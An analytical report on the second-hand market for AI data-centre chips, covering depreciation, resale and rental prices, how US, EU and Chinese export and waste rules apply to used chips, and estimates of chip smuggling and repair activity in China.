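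One neocloud operator, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, still has fully depreciated chips in its fleet. Accounting lives are a poor guide to how long chips stay in use. Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of their servers over six years. For 2025, Meta and Amazon changed their estimates in opposite directions, although they were buying much the same technology. Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years, which cut its annual depreciation by $2.9 billion, while Amazon shortened its own from six years to five for some equipment, citing the pace of AI development. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* suggests that chips lose value mainly because better ones come out, and much less because they wear out, which is consistent with chip lifetimes at Azure.

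### What a used chip is worth

Few owners will scrap old chips that stay valuable, and outsiders will have to pay well for them. If the chips' value collapses, outsiders can buy a lot of computing power cheaply. Kshirsagar, writing around the end of 2025, expects something closer to a collapse. He was contributing to a dispute over whether technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming that chips would last five or six years. The investor Michael Burry had estimated that the companies would understate their costs by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, because he thought a chip has only two or three good years.

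Kshirsagar argues that the resale market can't support the longer lifetimes. The market for old chips is small compared with Nvidia's data-centre sales, which exceeded $115 billion a year when he wrote. Each new generation does more work per dollar and per watt, which lowers what buyers will pay for the previous one. A used chip also needs power, cooling and people who know how to run it, and the companies that have those are mostly the ones with old chips to sell. He compares used chips to used Teslas, which lost 25% to 30% of their value a year after the company cut the price of new ones.

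Nvidia says that demand keeps old chips in use. Blockworks' *Friday charts* quotes Kress as saying that A100s the company shipped six years ago were "still running at full utilization today". Nvidia has an interest in saying this, since customers will pay more for a chip they can later resell.

Published prices for used chips vary so much that they could support either side. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), by the used-hardware firm Standard Mobile Company, gives A100 prices that are about a third of Barkr's in the same month.

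| Source | Kind of price | Used A100 | Used H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkr, April 2026 | Valuer's estimate of current sale prices | $10,000–15,000 | $25,000–30,000 |
| Philpot, early 2026 | Public listings for A100s; an eighth of a used server's price for H100s | $7,800–18,900 | $18,750–22,500 |
| Standard Mobile Company, April 2026 | Trader's estimate | $2,800–4,500 | – |
| IntuitionLabs, citing Compute Exchange, third quarter of 2026 | Marketplace's indicative range | $7,000–9,500 | $16,000–27,000 |
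| IntuitionLabs, citing online forums, 2025–26 | Asking prices and users' remarks | $2,000–4,500 | $18,000 |

The prices vary partly because the goods differ. The forum A100s have 40 gigabytes of memory, while Compute Exchange's range is for the 80-gigabyte version, and the forum H100s were unused and still in their boxes. Few of the prices are from confirmed sales, and a seller can ask any price. They also leave out China. James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that used A100 servers there tripled in price.

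Barkr's index follows each chip model over time, which is meant to keep changes in which models are on sale from distorting the trend. Its readings are hard to reconcile with a collapse. From 100 in July 2024, the index rose to 113.9 by June 2025, fell to 105.5 that December and reached a record 118.2 in March 2026, after rising nearly 8% in one month.

There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the index. It mixes public listings with Barkr's private transaction data, so it partly reflects asking prices. Barkr sells valuations to companies that lend against chips, so it benefits if they think chips are sound collateral. Philpot also describes used H100s reaching $50,000 in mid-2024 and then falling sharply, which doesn't fit well with a rising index. The index doesn't measure the loss on a new chip, which Barkr estimates at 30% to 40% of list price in the first year, before the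 value levels off for two to four years. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* is more optimistic and puts the H100 at nearly 80% of its original value.

Rents are easier to check, and at first they supported Kshirsagar's argument. Renting an H100 cost about $8 an hour in early 2024. By December 2025, he reported, the price had fallen to $2.10, and an A100 cost $1.35. He concluded that rents barely covered running costs, and that once Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) were widely available, H100s would become uneconomic "at any rental price" in data centres short of power.

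Rents then rose. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, Kress said that H100 rents had risen 20% since January and A100 rents nearly 15%. Eastmoney reported that by November customers were renewing long leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price. Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported that H100 rents had risen nearly 60% over the previous year. Some of these figures come from Nvidia, but outside data also show rents rising. SemiAnalysis, as quoted by IntuitionLabs, found that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. This gap is a good reason to distrust advertised prices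 for used chips as well.

Kshirsagar's forecast has been wrong so far. Blackwell became widely available, but the H100 became more expensive to rent. The error may come partly from his claim that Blackwell is 25 times as efficient. Philpot gives that figure for particular inference jobs, and in 16-bit arithmetic the B200 does only about 1.6 times as much per watt as the H100. Memory also seems to matter more to buyers than he allowed. At his own December prices, an A100 rented for 64% as much as an H100 despite having about a third of its speed. Barkr finds that resale prices follow memory more closely than speed, and an 80-gigabyte A100 has as much memory as an H100.

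His worry about a glut is harder to dismiss, because in 2026 supply mostly hadn't exceeded demand yet. That may be changing. Around the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a surplus that had built up suddenly in the preceding weeks. Some analysts cited by Sing Tao Daily had already suggested that the earlier rise in H100 rents reflected tighter credit, presumably because companies that can't borrow to buy new chips rent old ones. Rents have fallen for only a few weeks after a year of rises, but the fall makes it risky to assume that old chips will keep their price.

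### How many chips have been retired?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of displaced chips. Standard Mobile Company estimates that AI upgrades displaced $4.2 billion worth of chips in 2025 and 2026. That could be 900,000 to 1.5 million chips if they were A100s at the company's own prices, but fewer than 170,000 if they were H100s at Barkr's prices. Standard Mobile Company also describes large companies dropping plans to keep clusters that are "barely two years old" and selling them instead, which is hard to reconcile with the rents those chips were earning.

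Company accounts don't show what happens to retired AI chips either. Amazon disclosed that it had retired some servers and networking equipment early, mostly in the last quarter of 2024. IntuitionLabs points out that the filing doesn't establish that any of this was AI hardware or that anyone resold it.

The number of retired chips is probably small compared with the number in service, because new chips have been so hard to get. In August 2026 Nvidia said that its chips were fully utilised at every cloud company it supplies, and that it expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until its 2028 financial year ends in January 2028. An owner who can get only a limited number of new chips will usually add them to the old ones if there is power for both. A shortage of electricity gives owners a reason to replace old chips, as the per-kilowatt example showed, but they still need to have the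 new chips before they unplug the old ones. Delays in building data centres also keep old chips running. Barkr reports that about half of the facilities planned for 2026 were behind schedule, so a chip that is already installed and powered is worth more than the same chip in a warehouse.

Far more chips will be retired later. Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter that ended in October 2026, almost as much as the yearly figure Kshirsagar cited less than a year before. Philpot expects the chips companies are installing now to reach the resale market between 2028 and 2030. He uses round figures of $300 billion a year in spending and $35,000 a chip, which imply that each year's purchases would eventually put more than eight million chips up for replacement.

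## How do export rules treat a used chip?

US export law treats a used AI chip the same as a new one, regardless of its age or how many owners it has had. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on how fast the chip is, where it is going, who will have it and what they will do with it. If millions of the chips now going into data centres reach the resale market around 2030, most of their sellers will have to deal with US export law, whatever country they are in.

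### The rules follow the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers every item of US origin, wherever in the world it is. A separate clause covers advanced chips that foreign factories make with certain American technology, software or equipment, and it applies to every destination. This clause covers the A100, which is made in Taiwan. The text excludes some goods, such as newspapers and sheet music, but it has no exclusion for used goods.

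Many sales of even the fastest chips need no licence, although the export rules cover them. The rules distinguish three kinds of movement, which are easiest to see by following one server.

Suppose an American cloud company moves a server with eight A100s from Virginia to its own data centre in Germany. This is an export because the server has left the United States, even though no sale took place. As of December 2026, the company needs no licence for it. A few years later, it sells the server to an operator in Malaysia. Shipping the server from Germany to Malaysia is a re-export, because it moves between two foreign countries, and it needs a licence under a November 2026 rule. The Malaysian operator then sells the server to another Malaysian company. This is an in-country transfer because the user has changed, and it also needs a licence.

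A used server shipped through a third country counts as a re-export to its final destination. If a German data centre sent one to Shanghai through a warehouse in Singapore, the law would treat the shipment as a re-export to China. A change in what the owner uses the chip for can also count as an in-country transfer, even without a sale.

A company in Virginia could sell its used A100s to a broker in Texas without a licence, because a sale inside the United States is not an export. The broker would then be responsible for any export. The company would break the law only if it knew that the broker was planning an illegal shipment.

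### What a later seller has to find out

Under the regulations, sellers "know" something if they are aware that it is highly probable, and investigators may infer that awareness from a seller's deliberate failure to ask. Some licence requirements apply regardless of what the seller knows. The Malaysian operator needs a licence to sell its A100s locally whether or not it suspects the buyer, and a seller who ships without a required licence can face a civil penalty even if it did not know it needed one.

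The third owner of a server must therefore make much the same checks as Nvidia before selling it. It has to establish which controls apply to the chips, check the buyer against US blacklists, find out where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and ask what the chips are for. The parent's location matters because chips as fast as the A100 need a licence anywhere in the world if they are for a company, or a subsidiary of a company, based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates this requirement to November 2023. The Bureau issued the guidance in May 2026 because exporters had begun to ask whether it was still enforcing the rule, which it was.

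The Bureau also publishes lists of warning signs. The general list, an annex to the regulations, includes buyers who are vague about how they will use the product, turn down routine installation and maintenance, or give a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. Guidance from May 2025 on the diversion of AI chips adds customers that bought no such chips before the first controls in October 2022, customers that won't say where their parent company is based, and data centres that can't show they have the power and cooling to run the servers.

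These lists of warning signs suit a manufacturer better than a reseller. Used chips are usually sold without installation, and a broker may buy stock before it has a customer. A seller who stopped at every one of these signs would have trouble selling anything through brokers. Checking whether the buyer's site has enough power and cooling is more useful, since 10,000 A100s at 400 watts each need 4 megawatts for the chips alone, more than a small office has.

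The Bureau generally requires exporters to keep their records for five years. Cloud services have kept chips in use for seven years or more, so an exporter may have lawfully discarded the records of a chip's first export by the time its owner retires it. The Bureau can send its own officials abroad to check on a shipment, but they must follow the host country's laws as far as possible.

A past export violation also restricts what later owners can do with a chip. US law forbids anyone to buy, sell, store, use or service an item they know was exported illegally. A buyer who later learns that a batch of H100s was smuggled may therefore need the Bureau's permission to resell it or even get it repaired. Under the guidance of May 2026, "bona fide operators" of data centres who otherwise follow the rules may, until further notice, continue to use, store, service and dispose of the chips it covers.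 The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the Bureau had not defined a bona fide operator. Disposal presumably does not include selling the chips to another Chinese company, since that would be a new transfer with its own licence requirement.

### The performance score

The Bureau scores a chip's speed by its total processing performance, which is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Speedups from sparsity are not counted. The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits it does twice as many operations with half as many bits in each, so the score is the same.

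The main threshold is 4,800, which the A100 exceeds by only 4%. The V100, Nvidia's data-centre chip from 2017, does 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 125 × 16 = 2,000, well below the threshold.

If speed were the only test, a buyer could get around it with a larger number of small, efficient chips that each scored just under 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore added performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now falls under the strictest controls in either of two cases:

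- its score is at least 4,800, whatever its density
- its score is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92

A second tier below these has somewhat lighter controls, but sellers must still get a licence or notify the Bureau before a sale to China. This tier covers chips that score at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

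| Chip | Score | Density | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 × 16 = 2,000 | 2.5 | Below both tiers |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 2.9 | Below both tiers |
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 6.0 | Strictest tier |
| H200 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 19.4 | Strictest tier |
| B200 | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | Over 20 | Strictest tier |

The V100 falls outside the restrictions because its large size gives it a low density. Its speed of 2,000 is above the 1,600 threshold, but its silicon covers 815 square millimetres, so its density is only about 2.5. Density rises as manufacturers fit more transistors into the same space, so the density test tends to restrict newer chips but not older ones.

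Although the A100 only narrowly falls into the strictest tier, an owner could not sell it freely after disabling a few of its circuits. A score of 4,790 would only move it to the second tier. To clear both tiers, it would have to score less than 2,400, which means losing more than half its speed. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, scores 2,368, just under that limit.

Some restrictions apply even to a V100. Sales to heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran still need a licence, and so do sales of chips for a supercomputer in China. The regulations define a supercomputer by the speed of the whole system within a limited space, and about 13,000 V100s in one place would meet that definition.

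A chip's score doesn't change after the chip leaves the factory. In 2035 an A100 will still score 4,992, even if by then it is too slow for anyone in a rich country to want. Sellers will be able to export it freely only if the Bureau raises the threshold.

### How the lines have moved

Governments have raised such limits before. The United States controls ordinary computers by a different measure, adjusted peak performance, and it raised the main limit from 0.75 in 2006 to 29 in 2018. A computer just fast enough to need a licence in 2006 had less than a thirtieth of the performance that required one in 2018.

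For AI chips, by contrast, the rules have so far tightened as the chips aged. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first set of AI chip controls, also set a threshold score of 4,800, but it covered only chips that exceeded that score and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with slower connections, and sold it in China legally. A year later the Bureau dropped the connection test, which brought the A800 under control because it had the same score as the A100. Anyone outside China who had bought A800s as unrestricted goods then needed a licence to resell them to a Chinese company.

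The US government can also change the rules by sending a letter to a single company. In April 2025 it wrote to Nvidia that the company would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, although the chip was below every published threshold. That summer the government agreed to allow the sales in exchange for a share of the revenue. Such a letter binds the company that receives it, so it would not have covered a reseller with used H20s. The reseller also could not have learned of the restriction from any published rule.

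The most sweeping change, the worldwide limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), never took effect. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The framework stayed in the printed regulations for another eighteen months, so the text still required a licence for a shipment to Brazil even though the Bureau had said it would not enforce that requirement.

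In January 2026 the Bureau loosened its policy on China without changing which chips need a license. It had been rejecting almost all applications to send advanced chips there, under a policy known as presumption of denial. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), it now considers some applications case by case. The chip must score below 21,000, have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The H200 qualifies, with a score of 15,824 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The slower H100 and A100 also meet the two numerical limits, but the B200 exceeds both.

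The new policy applies to used chips only when they are exported from the United States. Re-exports and in-country transfers to Chinese users still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A retired H200 therefore has a possible legal route to Shanghai from Oregon but almost none from Frankfurt. The owner in Frankfurt could perhaps ship it to the United States and have someone export it from there, since the rule does not require the chip to be new or to have always been in the United States.

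But a broker would struggle to complete the application, because the rule's drafters clearly had a manufacturer's new stock in mind. The exporter has to report how many units of the chip American customers have received, certify that the sale will not delay any American orders, and show that it will not divert factory capacity from them. Unlike Nvidia, a second-hand dealer does not have that information. An independent American laboratory also has to test a sample of each shipment before it leaves.

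The rule also limits volume. For each product, China and Macau may receive no more than half the total performance that American customers have received. If American customers had received a million H200s, their limit would be 500,000. If one of those American customers then sold 10,000 used H200s to a Chinese buyer, the chips would count towards the 500,000, but the American figure would remain a million because the rule compares shipments rather than current holdings.

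### What changed in November 2026

A further rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally removed the abandoned worldwide framework and replaced it with licence requirements for a narrower set of destinations. The fastest chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau thinks diversion is more likely than usual. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule also restores the older licence requirements for several groups of countries that the United States considers a security concern, including China. The rule's summary of changes does not mention the January policy on H200s.

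American companies are exempt from the licence requirement in the five added countries if the exporter reports the shipment. A US cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence. It will need one to sell the used chips to a local buyer, because the exemption does not cover local buyers. It could still sell them to another American company in Malaysia, or ship them to a country with no licence requirement.

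The main purpose of the rule was to restrict rented computing power. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing over the internet was not an export. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that they were not allowed to import. The new rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre if the shipper knows that the data centre will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Large" means a combined score of more than 12 million, which is about 2,400 A100s, 760 H200s or 330 B200s. If an operator links several data centres to share work, their computing power counts as one total.

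This way of counting somewhat favours old chips. A German neocloud that rented 2,000 used A100s to a Chinese customer would stay under the threshold, at just under 10 million, but would exceed it with 3,000. Any number of V100s would be exempt from a licence under this rule, because it covers only shipments of chips already in the controlled categories.

The requirement also continues after the sale. If an operator bought used A100s for European customers and two years later started renting them to a Chinese company, the change of use would be an in-country transfer, and the operator would need a licence even though the chips were already installed. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies even if the current holder had nothing to do with the original export. A foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American parts can ordinarily fall outside US jurisdiction, but the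 new rule removes that exemption where the parties know of a prohibited use, so putting the chips in a locally built server does not avoid the requirement.

An exception covers the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Operators who were already supplying Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The Bureau is taking comments until January, and the threshold could change. For now, a buyer of a few thousand used A100s has to consider its future customers as well as the seller's paperwork.

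### Chinese, European and waste rules

China can block the import of a used chip even if the United States has licensed its export. The Chinese government wants its companies to use domestic chips, and it has restricted purchases of American ones mostly through instructions to companies and customs agents, which a foreign seller cannot easily look up. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia over the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it. In January 2026, as Washington was loosening its policy, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to let H200s in. Two weeks later it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand. A legal sale of used H200s would need approval from both governments, and either could withdraw it while the servers were being shipped.

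European sellers must follow European export rules as well as US ones. The European Union's regulation on dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses, requires authorisation before listed items leave the EU. National authorities can also require it for unlisted items that may have a military use in a country under an arms embargo. As in the United States, the rules apply to used goods as well as new ones. Most sales between member states need no authorisation. For example, EU law allows a German company to sell its old servers to a Portuguese one, but under US law the same sale is a re-export.

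Different laws apply if the equipment counts as waste. The Basel Convention, a treaty on the international movement of hazardous and other waste, has covered all electronic waste since January 2025. It requires the exporting country to notify the importing country and get its consent before a shipment leaves. The EU bans exports of electronic waste to countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and China has banned all imports of solid waste since 2021.

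Under the Basel Convention, whether a retired chip counts as waste depends on what its owner intends to do with it. A tested server on its way to a new user is normally not waste, however old it is, but a pallet of loose, untested A100 boards might be. Officials look for evidence that the equipment works and will be reused, such as the refurbisher's test results, a sales contract and proper packaging. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, and members may not trade covered waste with a non-member unless they have a separate agreement. This restriction could block an American company from sending broken boards to Asia for repair, even if the shipment complies with export controls.

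These waste rules are strictest on the chips that matter least. They may cover a dead board, which is useful at most for spare parts, but they don't cover a working one.

### Why export control is not a cap

None of these rules limits how many chips a company may own. An American cloud company can keep all its A100s and add a million B200s without ever filing an export application. Destroying the old chips gives it no right to buy new ones. Because a sale within the United States needs no licence, the Bureau has no running count of each company's chips. The volume limit on H200s and the 12-million threshold for data centres both restrict what Chinese users can get, though they may look like parts of a cap.

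A cap would give the seller a reason to get rid of chips, and export rules would then affect only where they could go. Those rules could restrict sales to countries under the cap while allowing sales to countries outside it. Suppose that the United States and China both accepted a capacity cap and Switzerland did not. An American company with surplus A100s would need a licence to sell them to a company in Shanghai, where they would count against China's limit, but could sell them without one to a Swiss company in Zurich, where no cap would apply.

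## Do used chips reach restricted countries today?

Large numbers of AI chips reach China despite the US licence rules, but most of those that prosecutors and journalists have traced were new. China also has a trade in used chips, with its own repair shops, but nobody has measured its size.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The fullest estimate, made by Epoch AI in April 2026, is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would account for most of China's AI computing power.

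Epoch AI estimated this in two ways, from the diversion of chips and from their resale in China, which should give roughly the same answer.

For the first count, Epoch AI starts with a list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduces this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of diverted computing power was detected. If, for example, 130,000 H100-equivalents remained after the reductions, a detection rate of 25% would imply a true total of 520,000, while a rate of 10% would imply 1.3 million and a rate of 80% about 160,000.

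The answer therefore depends heavily on the detection rate, which is close to a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It chose a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler can also expose earlier shipments. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

The second count multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024, reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* each found between 70 and 100 sellers, and spoke to 25 and 11 of them respectively. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. If 75 sellers each sold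 2,000 chips, the total would be 150,000, or about 183,000 with the chips that buyers arranged themselves.

The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two, with more weight on the first. This averaging narrows the interval as if the two methods made unrelated errors. Both rely partly on the same press investigations and probably count some of the same chips, so the true uncertainty may be wider.

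Two earlier estimates were somewhat lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk made the other.

| Period and unit | Earlier estimate (90% interval) | Epoch AI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
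| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Total, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its second method from CNAS. The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer chips.

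### Allegations and proof

Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, and neither is proven. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia servers to Chinese buyers. Epoch AI counts the alleged scheme as about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, although it alleges that most of the servers ordered through a front company went there.

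The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to Bloomberg, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equal to only about 86,000 at its sites. The difference is 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Chips missing from a data centre in Malaysia may not be in China, so Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 being there. The firmest count on the list is much smaller, at 1,776 H100s, and comes from a plea deal in the Hao Global case.

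Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has now accepted that smuggling happens. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that after 11 hours of questioning in the House of Representatives, he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he placed the diversion after computer makers had built the chips into systems for data centres and cloud companies. Nvidia struggles to identify users at that point because they are not its own customers, and someone who buys retired servers from one of those data centres is a further step removed from Nvidia.

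Huang's testimony did not settle whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. He told senators that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that it did not want them to look in some of the boxes. But he also defended his belief that it had not diverted chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The senators' accusations are not findings. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by citing "troubling reports" of diversion and promising to search for the facts (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

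### How much of it was used?

Epoch AI's list records chip models but not whether the chips had a previous owner, so age has to stand in for use.

| Cases | Chips | H100-equivalents | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | Half B200s |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | About 111,000 | 80% B200s |
| Seven smaller cases | About 28,000 | About 28,000 | H100s or equal in speed |
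| Three A100 cases | 466 | 147 | A100s |

The A100s account for about 0.05% of the computing power. One of the three cases is a student with six chips, which Epoch AI lists as A100s in one table and H100s in another. Its conversion of the six chips to 1.9 H100-equivalents fits only A100s.

The B200s, at least, were almost certainly new, since Nvidia started shipping them in large quantities in 2025, the same year they began turning up in China. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the *Financial Times* found that smugglers brought in $1 billion worth of chips, including B200s, in three months that year. No data centre had worn out a B200 by then, and few would have wanted to replace one.

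Still, 466 is probably far below the real number of used chips, because investigators tend to notice big orders and miss small ones. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips led to a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. A dealer who buys three old servers from a bankrupt start-up gets no such visit. Shilov reports in *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China* that Nvidia has acknowledged it can't track second-hand sales. Many of the sellers the *Wall Street Journal* found had only dozens of chips a month, and Epoch AI's list of counted cases leaves them out. Some of the H100s may also have been second-hand.

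However, an A100 sold in China may be new. Traders in Shenzhen were selling A100s for about $20,000 each in June 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Supplies Nvidia AI Semiconductors on the Black Market*. Buyers elsewhere could still get new ones that year for $10,000 to $15,000, according to Standard Mobile Company. Some A100s in China were also not smuggled, because Nvidia sold the chip there legally for about two years before the US ban of 2022.

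The assumptions behind the estimates give a rough upper limit for smuggled A100s. For 2024, CNAS assumed that about two-thirds of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, and Epoch AI assumed 83%. If the rest were A100s, smugglers brought in about 45,000 of them under CNAS's assumptions and 29,000 under Epoch AI's. That would be 9,000 to 14,000 H100-equivalents, or at most around 2% of Epoch AI's total, even if every A100 was second-hand. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes a roughly even split between H100s and Blackwell chips, which implies few A100s. These shares are modelling choices rather than counts, and they give no information about used H100s. But they suggest that old chips could make up a fair share of the units smuggled while adding very little computing power.

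### The used trade inside China

The most direct report of retired foreign chips entering China dates from August 2025, just after Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20. Li's *China reportedly turning to second-hand Nvidia A100, H100 GPUs after H20 ban* describes a surge of second-hand AI training systems from overseas, citing industry sources who spoke of large volumes of retired high-end equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* reports that firms stripped these machines down and rebuilt them as cheap inference systems.

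The choice makes technical sense because an A100 has about twice the H20's export-control score and runs the same Nvidia software that developers already use. But the report cites unnamed sources and gives no figure, so "large volumes" could mean 1,000 chips or 50,000. It establishes only that traders were talking about such a flow.

There is better evidence from the repair business. Around a dozen small companies in China were fixing Nvidia AI chips by July 2025, according to a Reuters investigation in BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*. They worked mostly on H100s, but also on A100s and other models. One firm handled up to 500 chips a month and had a room for 256 servers for testing repairs under realistic conditions. Its owners had fixed gaming cards for 15 years and started on AI chips only in late 2024. A second firm, which had previously rented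 out chips, could repair up to 200 a month.

The first firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan a chip, or $1,400 to $2,800, and the second about 10% of the chip's original price. Customers had few alternatives, because Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China. Nvidia calls using such products without its support "a nonstarter", but it seems possible, though expensive, judging by the repair firms' orders.

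The two firms would repair 8,400 chips a year at full capacity. Industry sources told Reuters that a chip generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, so that workload would correspond to 17,000 to 42,000 chips in use. But the sources may have been thinking only of the chips they receive for repair, which are the ones that broke. At the failure rate of 6% to 9% a year suggested by Meta's training run, the same workload would correspond to 93,000 to 140,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips is large enough to include either range.

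None of this shows that the chips were already used when they arrived. An H100 smuggled in new in 2023 and run day and night until 2025 would end up in the same repair shops. But the shops do make worn chips more valuable, because a buyer in Shenzhen can have an A100 with a broken fan or a faulty memory module fixed for a couple of thousand dollars and use it again.

Some repairers salvage working parts from dead boards and rebuild cards by hand with more memory than Nvidia's own versions have. Reporters from Gamers Nexus, a computer-hardware outlet, met them while travelling through Hong Kong, Shenzhen and other cities to interview people along the supply chain for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). One man treated moving a processor from one board to another as routine. The reporters also spoke to a buyer in the United States who strips graphics cards and ships the processors to Chinese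 companies, in breach of US law. Another smuggler tested his purchases on a rig inside a Prius that he drove around several western states.

Much of this concerns graphics cards rather than data-centre servers, and one person with a car does not move 10,000 chips. But the same skills could return to use the loose A100s that sell cheaply in the West. They also make small shipments harder to recognise, because a bare processor looks much less like controlled AI hardware than a complete server does.

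### What the price of an A100 shows

In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the price of an A100 server in China had risen from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the price rose from about $28,000 to as much as $83,000. If the server holds eight chips, the price per chip, including its share of the rest of the machine, rose from about $3,500 to as much as $10,400. James repeats the yuan prices but converts the higher one to $82,000 in one sentence and $67,000 in another. The second conversion implies about nine yuan to the dollar, but the *Financial Times* report used a rate of a little over seven, equating 8 million yuan with $1.1 million (as quoted in OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*).

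In late 2025, before prices rose, an A100 in China cost about what Standard Mobile Company quoted elsewhere a few months later, and at most half what other dealers were asking. In 2024, a customer in China could rent eight A100s for $6 an hour, less than in the United States. At these prices, smugglers had little to gain from bringing A100s into China, so the supply of old chips probably came largely from stock already there, including A100s that companies had imported before the ban.

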